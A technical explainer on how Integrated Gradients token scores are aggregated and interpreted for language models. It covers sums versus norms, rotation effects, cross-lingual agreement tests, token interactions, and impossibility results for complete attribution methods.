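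Completeness also holds for these token scores. All the dimension scores add up to F(x) − F(x'), and summing them by token first doesn't change the total. For the same reason, the analyst can add token scores to get word scores, and word scores to get sentence scores. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly combined the scores for each pixel's colour channels in their image experiments.

Sarpong and Commey list pieces of words, tokens, phrases, sentences and whole documents as possible units for explaining a language model. With IG, the analyst can compute the dimension scores once and choose the unit afterwards, whereas the Shapley value requires choosing the unit first. For the function x₁x₂x₃ with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, both methods give each feature 1/3, so x₁ and x₂ together have 2/3. But if the analyst treats x₁ and x₂ as one unit from the start, the Shapley value gives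 that unit 1/2.

### Means, absolute values and norms

Analysts also combine dimension scores in other ways. Some take the mean, which is the sum divided by the number of dimensions, d. Others add up the absolute values, which ignores the scores' signs. Others use the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared scores, or the length of the score vector.

A small linear model shows the differences. It has two tokens, A and B, with two embedding dimensions each:

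F = 3a₁ − 3a₂ + 0.5b₁ + 0.5b₂

Both tokens have the embedding (1, 1), and the baseline is zero. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so scores that satisfy completeness must add up to 1. The slopes are constant, so each dimension's score is its coefficient times its value.

| | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension scores | 3 and −3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 |
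| Mean | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| L2 norm | 4.24 | 0.71 | 4.95 |

Every token has the same number of dimensions, d, so the mean keeps completeness up to a factor of 1/d. It ranks tokens in the same order as the sum, and multiplying by d restores the original units. The absolute values and the norm don't keep completeness, because their totals have no fixed relation to the change in output. Dividing the norms by 4.95 would make them add up to 1, but any set of positive numbers can be rescaled to do that. Neither the absolute values nor the norm can be negative, so they can't show that a token lowered the output.

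A token's score can depend on whether the analyst discards the signs before or after adding its dimension scores. Prasad and colleagues took the absolute value of each token's score because they expected people's explanations to cover both words that supported the correct label and words that pointed away from it. If the token scores are sums, A still gets 0, because its dimension scores have already cancelled out. Taking absolute values before adding gives A a score of 6.

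The order of the steps also matters for words made of several tokens. *Inseq* gives the example of "Explanation", which a model might split into "Expl" and "anation". Suppose their dimension scores are (3, −1) and (−3, 2). Adding all four numbers gives the word a score of 1 in any order. If we use norms instead, adding the two lists first gives (0, 1), which has a norm of 1, while taking each token's norm first and then adding the norms gives about 6.77.

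### A token whose scores cancel

The sum says that A contributed nothing, while the norm makes it by far the more important token. To see which is right, change A and recompute the output:

| Embedding of A | Output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in the input | 1 |
| (0, 0), the baseline | 1 |
| (1, 0), another word | 4 |
| (0, 1), another word | −2 |

Setting A's embedding to zero doesn't change the output, so the sum of 0 correctly gives the effect of removing A. But replacing A with a word whose embedding is (1, 0) raises the output by 3. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores A or that the choice of word there doesn't matter.

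If the analyst had used the replacement as the baseline, the sum would give the effect of the replacement. With A's baseline at (1, 0) and B unchanged, A's dimension scores are 0 and −3. They sum to −3, the original text's output of 1 minus the altered text's output of 4. The original scores correctly cancel because they compare A with a zero vector, which has the same effect as A in this model.

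A large norm can indicate that large positive and negative scores have cancelled, but it doesn't measure the effect of replacing the token. If A's embedding were (0.1, 0.1), its scores would be 0.3 and −0.3, with a norm of only 0.42. Replacing A with the word at (1, 0) would still raise the output by 3.

### The norm depends on the choice of axes

The norm has another defect: it can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. The values in an embedding are coordinates, and the same vector has different coordinates on different axes. Suppose someone turns the axes for both tokens by 45 degrees, so that the first new axis points along (1, 1). Both embeddings become (1.41, 0). In the new coordinates, the model is

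F = −4.24a₂ + 0.71b₁

The model still gives the same output for every text, as long as every word's embedding uses the new coordinates. For example, the word that was at (1, 0) is now at (0.71, −0.71), and putting it in A's place still raises the output by 3. But both of A's scores are now 0, because its first value is multiplied by a slope of 0 and its second value is 0.

| | A's dimension scores | A's sum | A's norm | B's dimension scores | B's sum | B's norm |
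|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 3 and −3 | 0 | 4.24 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

A's norm falls from 4.24 to 0, and B now ranks higher. The sums stay the same because a dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, which rotation preserves. The change in the norm is consistent with implementation invariance, which applies to networks that give the same outputs for the same numerical inputs, because here the embeddings have new values.

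The same thing can happen in real language models. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer's embeddings can be rotated without changing its output if its weights are adjusted to match. The proof covers transformers that use RMSNorm, a normalisation layer that divides a vector by its length. Rotation doesn't change the length, so rotating a vector before normalisation gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. The weights of each block can then undo the rotation on the way in and restore it on the way out. Ashkboos and colleagues used this to compress models by choosing axes that put most of the information in a few dimensions and deleting some of the others.

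Another common layer, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of a vector's values. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this treats one direction differently from the rest, so an arbitrary rotation would change the layer's result. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by first moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

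Rotating a Llama model can therefore change the norms IG produces without changing any of the model's answers. This weakens the finding that early tokens dominate IG in Llama 3.2, because Liu and colleagues scored tokens by the norm. Rotation doesn't change the length of the plain gradient, which is one of the scores Bastings and colleagues tested.

Shifting the coordinates, by contrast, can also change the sum. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared networks that made the same predictions even though their inputs differed by a constant. Gradient times input gave the networks different scores, and IG sometimes did too, depending on the baseline and the kind of shift. In the linear model, suppose that A's first value is stored as 2 instead of 1 and the network subtracts the extra 1. With a zero baseline, A's scores become 6 and −3, which sum to 3 instead of 0. The scores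 change because a stored value of 0 now means what −1 meant before, so the zero baseline represents a different input. Moving the baseline to (1, 0) restores the original scores.

### Comparing scores across translations

Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared the mean with the L2 norm experimentally in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language*. They wanted to test faithfulness without deleting words, since deletion produces unnatural texts. They started from Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. A sentence and its translation are similar inputs for a multilingual model, so a faithful method should give high scores to corresponding words in both.

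They used XNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in 15 languages for the task of judging entailment. They trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples of the task, and then compared English with Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French:

1. They scored every word in the English text and in its translation. For IG, the baseline was the padding embedding.
2. Alignment software matched the words. Where one English word matched several foreign ones, as "8pm" matches "20 Uhr", they added the foreign scores.
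3. They calculated the rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores, then averaged it over texts and languages.

They also ran the two usual deletion tests on the English texts, removing the highest-scoring words in one and everything else in the other, and measured how much the prediction's probability fell. In each test, F was either the model's score for its top prediction or its loss, which measures the error against the correct label.

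| Test of IG | F | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across translations (higher is better) | Top prediction | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| | Loss | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Probability lost without the top words (higher is better) | Top prediction | 0.304 | 0.310 |
| | Loss | 0.293 | 0.316 |
| Probability lost with only the top words (lower is better) | Top prediction | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| | Loss | 0.231 | 0.280 |

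The norm agreed far better across translations. The deletion tests showed much smaller differences, and the mean did better in one of the four comparisons. The results varied by model. With the top prediction as F, removing the top words produced a drop of 0.353 for XLM-R using the mean and 0.321 using the norm, compared with 0.256 and 0.299 for mBERT.

Zaman and Belinkov recommended the L2 norm for most methods. They gave more weight to the translation test because it separated the methods more clearly. The standard deviation across methods was 0.25 on the translation test, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 on the deletion tests. They attributed the small differences in the deletion tests to noise from unnatural inputs.

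### What agreement across translations can show

A test can separate methods clearly without measuring faithfulness. Zaman and Belinkov also scored each word by the length of its embedding alone. This score doesn't depend on the model's prediction, yet its agreement across translations was 0.70, higher than IG's 0.61. On the removal test, it scored almost the same as IG with the L2 norm (0.311 against 0.310).

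Embedding length may also explain some of IG's agreement. Each IG score is a slope multiplied by a change in the embedding, so words with embeddings far from the baseline tend to have larger score norms. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, and *NormXLogit* (2024) found that multiplying another score by the embedding's length could make explanations more faithful. If "the" and its German equivalents have short embeddings while nouns have long ones, the score norms will agree across languages whatever the model is predicting. That agreement would show that the model represents the words similarly, but not that they had the same effect on this answer.

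Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Zaman and Belinkov included occlusion, which replaces one word at a time with padding and records the change in output. Although occlusion directly measures the effect of removing a word, its agreement across translations was only 0.15. Removing matching words may really affect the model differently in different languages. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues that scores in similar tests may change because the model's reasoning changed, in which case a faithful method should give different scores.

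The model's answer can also differ between languages. mBERT was right on 81% of the English examples but only 71% of the German ones, so its top prediction must sometimes have changed in translation. When it did, the signed scores explain different answers, and a word that supports one may count against the other. With the loss as F, both sets of scores concern the correct label, and the agreement for IG with the mean rose from 0.19 to 0.24. Norms avoid this problem because they discard the signs. The signs seem to account for much of the gap between the mean and the norm. When Zaman and Belinkov took absolute values of the plain gradient before applying either one, agreement across translations was almost the same for the mean (0.568) and the norm (0.566).

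They did check two of the test's assumptions. Matching words at random brought the correlations close to zero, so the agreement depends on correct translation pairs. The multilingual models also represented translated texts more similarly than models trained on one language did. But agreement averaged 0.14 for Thai, 0.27 for Swahili and 0.25 for Urdu, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 for the four main languages. It was generally lower where the models were less accurate.

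Later work also suggests that scores may differ between languages. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) cites studies in which translating a text shifted its scores. *ICE* (2026) tested attributions by changing the input and found that faithfulness ranged from 12.0% to 82.7% across models, languages and ways of deleting words. One possible cause is that some tokenizers split words in certain languages into many pieces, which spreads a word's score across them. Adding the pieces' scores restores the word's total, but splitting doesn't explain the whole pattern. GPT-2 reached 66% in Hindi, where it used 8.1 times as many tokens, but only 15.8% in French, where it used 1.8 times as many. *ICE* concludes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, language, dataset and deletion method.

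### Keeping or discarding the sign

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tests the related choice of whether to keep the sign of a token's score. It trains RoBERTa on texts with varying numbers of masked words, so that masking no longer produces unfamiliar inputs. It then masks the highest-scoring tokens first and measures how much faster performance falls than with random masking. Higher values are better.

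| Method | Dataset | Signed | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | SST2 (film reviews) | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| IG | bAbI-2 (synthetic questions) | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Gradient times input | SST2 | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Gradient times input | bAbI-2 | 19.7 | 27.3 |

For IG, keeping the sign helped on both datasets. This makes sense because ranking by absolute value also puts tokens that counted against the prediction near the top, and masking those can help the model. The paper leaves open whether the comparison is fair, since signed scores can single out the tokens that support an answer, and masking those pushes the model towards the opposite answer. For gradient times input, discarding the sign helped, so signed scores aren't always better.

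The paper represents each token as a one-hot vector over the vocabulary, with 1 in the token's own entry and 0 in the rest. With a baseline of zeros, only the token's own entry can have a nonzero score, and that score equals the sum over the token's embedding dimensions. The absolute version takes the absolute value of this sum, after any positive and negative dimension scores have cancelled. These results therefore don't compare the sum with the L2 norm.

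Scores can also cancel when an analyst adds them across texts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures how parts of a model affect one another over a whole dataset. If one part raises another's activity in some texts and lowers it in others, the total could be near zero, so the paper also uses a version of the measure that ignores signs. That version can show that two parts are strongly connected, but not whether one raises or lowers the other's activity.

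### From tokens to sentences

For long prompts, analysts often want one score per sentence. Adding the token scores preserves the total, but positive and negative scores can cancel here too. If a review's praise scores 0.5 and its criticism scores −0.5, a sentence made up of the two gets a score of 0, even though each part has a large score.

Some methods average the token scores instead. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace how sentences in a prompt affect a model's answer, both directly and through the text the model writes before the answer. They use IG or another method to score the effect of every earlier token on every generated token. For each pair of sentences, they average the scores over all pairs of tokens, one from each sentence. They then set negative values to 0 and rescale the scores for each generated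 sentence to add up to 1.

The table follows these steps for an invented prompt and a single generated token whose IG scores sum to 0.8.

| Prompt sentence | Tokens | Sum | Average | After removing negatives and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Averaging over embedding dimensions is harmless because every token has the same number of them. Sentences differ in length, so averaging over tokens divides each sum by a different number. The result is no longer a fixed fraction of the change in output, and the ranking of sentences can change. For example, sentence 2 has the largest sum, but sentence 1 has the largest average. An average can still show where the scores are most concentrated. Multiplying it by the number of tokens recovers the sum, but only before the later steps.

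Rescaling makes any set of scores with at least one positive value add up to 1, so a sum of 1 doesn't show completeness. In this example, Sentence 3 lowered the total by 0.8, but with negative values removed it looks the same as a sentence with no effect. Walker and Ewetz remove negative values because following them through several generated sentences makes the signs flip and the scores unstable.

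They tested this choice on 100 questions with Qwen 3 8B by removing the highest-scoring sentences, where lower results are better. For a method based on replacing sentences, the result was 0.186 with both steps, 0.212 without rescaling and 0.214 without either. For a method that multiplies IG scores by attention weights, the results were 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354, so the two steps made little difference. They didn't compare averaging with adding.

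Even the plain sum of a token's or sentence's scores can differ from the effect of removing that token or sentence when it interacts with the rest of the text.

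## Does a token's score predict the effect of removing it?

We can isolate the effect of interactions between tokens by representing each token as a single number, 1 if present and 0 if absent, and setting every token to 0 in the baseline. There are then no embedding dimensions to combine, and the baseline represents absence by definition.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose one model outputs 1 only if two tokens are both present (AND), and another outputs 1 if at least one of them is present (OR):

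AND: F = x₁x₂

OR: F = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

AND is the earlier product, in which each token scores 1/2 and has a removal effect of 1. Under OR, the slope for x₁ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is 1 − α, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages 1/2. So x₁ again scores 1/2, and by symmetry so does x₂.

But removing one token under OR changes nothing, because the other token is still there. A score of 1/2 therefore goes with a removal effect of 1 in one model and 0 in the other, and an analyst who sees only the scores can't tell which model produced them.

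Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, find both AND and OR interactions in ordinary sentences. In "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only together, so masking any one of them removes that meaning. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective alone makes the sentence negative, so only masking both removes the effect.

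If the output requires all of k tokens, each scores 1/k, but removing any one reduces the output to zero, so the gap between score and effect grows with k. If any one of the k tokens is enough, each still scores 1/k, but removing one changes nothing. Scores can also rank tokens in the opposite order from their removal effects. In F = x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅/2, the first four tokens score 1/4 each and x₅ scores 1/2, but removing one of the first four lowers F by 1, while removing x₅ lowers it by only 1/2.

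### A token that scores zero

A token can score 0 even though the whole output depends on it. Take

F = x₁(x₂ − 1/2)

and let x₁ stand for "bad" and x₂ for "not" in a film review, with positive outputs for praise.

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "bad" | −1/2 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "not bad" | 1/2 |

The slope for "bad" is x₂ − 1/2. It rises from −1/2 to 1/2 along the path and averages 0, so "bad" scores 0. The slope for "not" is x₁, which averages 1/2, so "not" scores 1/2. The scores add up to the output of 1/2, as completeness requires. But removing "bad" lowers the output from 1/2 to 0, and removing "not" lowers it from 1/2 to −1/2, a change of 1.

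The score for "bad" is 0 because its contributions from the two halves of the path cancel. Adding more of "bad" lowers the output near the baseline, where "not" is mostly absent, and raises it near the real input, where "not" is mostly present. Each word here is a single number, so there are no separate dimension scores to cancel inside a token.

A small change to the model gives a score with the wrong sign. In F = x₁(x₂ − 0.7), "bad" scores −0.2, but removing it lowers the output from 0.3 to 0. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) call scores for continuous features qualitatively faithful if, at least near the input, raising a feature with a positive score raises the output and raising one with a negative score lowers it. The score of −0.2 fails this test too, because the output's slope with respect to "bad" is 0.3 at the input.

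### How IG divides a joint effect

The change in output from no tokens to two tokens has three parts:

- a = F(1, 0) − F(0, 0), the effect of adding only the first token
- b = F(0, 1) − F(0, 0), the effect of adding only the second
- c = F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0), the joint effect, which appears only when both are present

In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) call these parts synergies and extend them to groups of any size. They prove that only this division satisfies four conditions, including completeness and a score of 0 for any group containing a feature that never affects the output.

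In the models above, IG gives the first token a score of a + c/2 and the second b + c/2. Removing the first token subtracts a + c from the output, because the token's own effect and the entire joint effect both disappear. Removing the second subtracts b + c for the same reason.

| Model | a | b | c | IG scores | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
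| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 |
| x₁(x₂ − 1/2) | −1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1 |

In every row, the removal effect is the score plus c/2. You can't determine c from the scores, so a token with a score of 1/2 can have any removal effect.

IG doesn't always divide a joint effect equally. Under its rule for monomials, the features of x₁²x₂ score 2/3 and 1/3, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2. The scores follow the exponents because differentiating brings each exponent down as a factor, and the rest of the integral is the same for both features.

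Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider splitting credit in proportion to the exponents more equitable than splitting it equally. That makes sense for quantities that vary continuously but is harder to defend for tokens. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂ give the same output for every combination of present and absent tokens. The extra credit for x₁ reflects only how the model treats partially present tokens. Neither split predicts the effect of removing a token, since removing either one lowers the output by 1.

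### Scoring the interactions themselves

One remedy is to report the joint effects separately. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, which applies IG a second time to divide each token's IG score among the tokens that produced it. This is possible because the score is itself a function of the input. The method gives a main effect for each token and an interaction for each pair, which together still add up to F(x) − F(x').

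For AND, Integrated Hessians gives an interaction of 1/2 and two main effects of 1/4. For OR, it gives an interaction of −1/2 and two main effects of 3/4, so it distinguishes the two models, while IG does not. Janizek and colleagues use a third example, XOR, where the output is high only if exactly one feature is present. In the version x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, IG scores both tokens 0 when both are present, as it would for an empty input, even though removing either one would raise the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Hessians gives a negative interaction between them.

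The calculation needs second derivatives, which are 0 almost everywhere in a ReLU network. After training, Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape.

A DistilBERT model classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller network classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". When several negative adjectives described the same noun, the method found positive interactions between them, because they were redundant and each extra adjective made the others matter less.

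Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object that Integrated Hessians splits up purely joint effects. In x₁x₂, neither token has an effect alone, yet Integrated Hessians assigns half of the output to main effects. Their modified version assigns the effects of single features and pairs directly, and divides only effects that involve three or more features.

Other methods measure interactions by masking different combinations of words. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's score for the next token as a sum of AND and OR effects. Matching the model closely on every masked version of a prompt typically takes 50 to 150 effects. In one prompt, "strong" and "spatial" together raised the score for "variation" by 0.87. In another, the presence of either "fly" or "airspace" lowered the score for "rules" by 0.53.

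Whether an effect counts as AND or OR depends partly on how the model is described. The OR model above can be described as a single OR effect, or as two individual effects of 1 and a joint AND effect of −1. Li and Zhang choose the mix of AND and OR effects with the smallest total size, which keeps the list of effects short.

Masking every combination of words soon becomes impractical, since 20 words have over a million masked versions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter and chooses masks to find them, so it can handle inputs of about 1,000 words. In the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative. Methods with one score per word gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores but couldn't show that the two work as a pair.

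Kang and colleagues also used each explanation to predict the model's output under 10,000 random masks per text. SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score words individually. A faster successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), found features that influenced the output over 20% more than those chosen by individual scores. Kang and colleagues didn't test IG, but adding up its token scores would also leave out interactions between tokens.

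### When a document repeats itself

The OR case is common in long documents, which often state a fact more than once. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked a sample of questions about long documents and found that 19.5% relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the correct evidence. They then masked parts of the documents and counted how many of the correct answers stayed correct.

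| Model | Repeated fact, marked location masked | Repeated fact, all known copies masked | Unrepeated fact, marked location masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

The percentages for repeated facts rest on only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but in all four models, removing one copy usually made no difference and removing all of them often did. Yuan and colleagues conclude that masking one location tests whether the answer depends on that location, while masking every copy tests whether it depends on the fact.

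They also tried ContextCite, which scores each passage by removing random parts of the text and fitting a linear model to the results. When a fact was repeated, its marked passage scored about a third as much as the marked passage for an unrepeated fact. All the copies together scored about as much as a single passage with an unrepeated fact. This resembles the OR example, where each token's share is 1/2 and each removal effect is 0. For someone who wants to know whether the model used the fact at all, the total of the shares is more informative here than any single removal effect.

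*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats this splitting as a weakness. It adds duplicate passages to a model's input and measures how much the attribution splits among the copies. But IG can't avoid this splitting if two copies are interchangeable, because symmetry preservation requires them to get the same score.

Neither shares nor removal effects show which copy the model used. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether the drop in an answer's likelihood after removing a passage could identify the source of a model's claim. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the drop scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same claim from another passage or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source it used.

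### When the score and the removal effect agree

IG's token score always equals the removal effect if the model is additive across tokens:

F = f₁(token 1) + f₂(token 2) + … + fₙ(token n)

The slopes for a token's dimensions then depend only on that token, so changes in the other tokens along the path don't affect them. Summed over its dimensions, the token's score is the change in its own function fᵢ between baseline and input, and removing the token undoes exactly that change. This holds however complicated each fᵢ is. If only one token is free of interactions, its score still correctly predicts the effect of removing it, even if the other tokens interact with each other.

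The model also has to be additive at the points between baseline and input. The earlier function x₁ + x₂ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ is additive on every real text, and removing either token lowers its output by 1, but the tokens' IG scores are 0 and 2.

Additivity also depends on the choice of output. Suppose two words each independently add 2 to the gap between the logits of two options. If F is the logit gap, both scores and both removal effects are 2. If F is the probability, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.982, and each word scores 0.241. But either word alone gives a probability of 0.881, so removing the other lowers the output by only 0.101. The removal effect is smaller than the score because the probability saturates, which makes the words partly redundant.

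Ancona and colleagues found that a very shallow network for classifying IMDB film reviews was nearly additive. Each word had much the same effect whatever its context, so IG, removal effects and the other methods they tested gave equivalent results. A model that classifies "bad" as negative, "not" as neutral and "not bad" as positive can't be additive.

The score and the removal effect also agree whenever the baseline differs from the input in only one token, as in Sequential IG. Otherwise, they can still agree by chance. In x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, the joint effects of x₁ with x₂ and x₁ with x₃ cancel, so x₁'s score and removal effect are both 1.

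### Why one number can't do both jobs

Removal effects generally don't sum to the total change in output, so using them as the scores would generally violate completeness. With two tokens, they sum to (a + c) + (b + c), while the total change is a + b + c. The joint effect c appears twice because removing either token destroys it. A joint effect of k tokens appears k times. For two tokens, then, the scores can satisfy completeness and match both removal effects only if c = 0.

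With more tokens, the surplus from one interaction can offset the deficit from another. Let x₁ and x₂ form an AND while x₃ and x₄ form an OR:

F = x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₃x₄

The removal effects are 1, 1, 0 and 0, while IG scores all four tokens 1/2. Both sets sum to the output of 2, so both satisfy completeness here, but only the first gives the effect of removing each token. Even adding the removal effects can give the wrong answer for a pair, since removing x₃ and x₄ together lowers the output by 1, not 0.

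Ancona and colleagues generalised this into a property called sensitivity-n. Scores satisfy it if, for every group of n features, the scores in the group add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Removal effects satisfy it for n = 1, and IG satisfies it when n is the total number of features. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the five methods they studied, including removal effects and IG, can satisfy it for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one score per feature can't fully describe how features interact.

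In one experiment, researchers deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in the order that each method ranked them. Deleting pixels in order of their removal effects changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect.

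## Can a complete method fail to reveal what a model depends on?

When a model has only one feature, there are no interactions between features, so the score always equals the removal effect. Even then, the score may not show how the output responds to a change smaller than removal. Three functions illustrate this, each with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first is the straight line f(x) = x. The second is a peak that climbs to 2 at x = 0.5, falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. The third is a plateau that climbs to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there.

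| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at the input | Change in output if x rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Peak | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Plateau | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Completeness forces all three scores to be 1. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether raising x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result about this ambiguity in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024, first released in 2022). The result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, a widely used method that estimates Shapley values.

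### Reading scores as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the model near the input, such as "raising this feature slightly raises the output" and "raising it slightly lowers the output". A test is any rule for choosing between them from the scores. The rule could simply choose the first hypothesis whenever the feature's score is positive, but it could also use every feature's score at once or include a coin flip.

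Two numbers describe how good the rule is. Its sensitivity is the probability that it chooses the second hypothesis when that one is true, and its specificity is the probability that it chooses the first when that one is true. (Sensitivity here is the statistical term, unrelated to the axioms of the same name.) Each number is the worst case over all the models that fit the relevant hypothesis.

A perfect rule has a sensitivity and specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the scores and picks the second hypothesis 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and for any guesser of this kind the two numbers add up to 1. The main theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

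specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

### The assumptions and the proof

Completeness has its usual meaning, except that SHAP compares the output with the average output over many reference inputs, not with the output at a single baseline. Linearity lets the proof treat a sum of functions one part at a time. The theorem also needs two assumptions.

The result that a complete method can fail requires, among other things, that the baseline lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the hypotheses are about. If the question is what happens when x falls from 1 to 0.9, and the baseline is 0.9, the score gives the answer directly.

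The other assumption is that the class of possible models includes functions that treat each feature separately and consist of a few straight pieces. Linear models are too simple, because their slope is the same everywhere and can be read from the score. Neural networks easily qualify, since the peak needs only two ReLUs. It equals 4ReLU(x) − 6ReLU(x − 0.5) for positive x, and the plateau equals 2ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5).

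The proof constructs one model for each hypothesis and gives both models the same scores. Each has the form

F = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With a single baseline, feature i then scores fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x'ᵢ), which depends on the function's value at only two points. We can therefore give fᵢ any behaviour near xᵢ and bend it farther from xᵢ so that it reaches the required value at the baseline. The line and the peak are two such functions, which behave differently near xᵢ but get the same score.

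If a rule chooses the second hypothesis with probability q when it receives these scores, q is the same for both models, because both produce the same scores. The rule's sensitivity can't be more than q, and its specificity can't be more than 1 − q, so their sum can't exceed 1. This limit applies to any rule that uses only these scores.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. The first is recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better decision. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant whose savings have a positive score. Advising the applicant to save more could be a mistake. If the model's rating rises to a peak and then falls as savings grow, and the applicant is already past the peak, saving a little more would lower the rating.

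The second use is finding spurious features, which a model shouldn't rely on. An X-ray classifier, for example, might respond to the hospital's label on the image. The two hypotheses here are that the output stays constant when the feature changes near the input, and that it varies. The plateau scores 1 even though its output is constant near the input. The function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) has the opposite problem. It rises to 1 and returns to 0 at x = 1, so it scores 0 although its slope there is −2. A score of 0 therefore doesn't rule out that the model relies on a spurious feature.

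If the integral is accurate, a nonzero IG score proves that the feature affects the output somewhere on the path from the baseline to the input. For text, that may be only at a point such as a half-scaled embedding, which generally doesn't match any real token.

### Why the plain gradient escapes

The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its values at the input are 1, −2 and 0 for the line, peak and plateau, so it distinguishes the three. When the gradient isn't 0, its sign shows whether a small enough increase in the input raises or lowers the output.

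How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on the model. In the peak example, the gradient correctly predicts that lowering x raises the output, until x reaches 0.25, where the output is back to 1. Below that point the prediction is wrong, and at x = 0 the output has fallen by 1, which matches the IG score. The gradient describes very small changes and the IG score describes the full change to x = 0, so neither covers everything in between. A function can have any slope at the input and turn sharply just beyond it, so the gradient guarantees nothing about a change of a fixed size unless there is a limit on how fast the slope can vary.

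### Average cases and trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem arises. For one simple family of polynomials, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that the score has the wrong sign for the model's behaviour near the input with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5, where random guessing would have a probability of 0.5.

How often the score and the slope differ in sign depends on which models and baselines we average over. Take f(x) = ax + bx² at x = 1, with a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. With a baseline of 0, the score is a + b and the slope at the input is a + 2b, and their signs differ 10% of the time. With a baseline of −1, the squared term cancels, so the score is 2a and contains no information about b. Its sign differs from the slope's 35% of the time, even though the models are the same.

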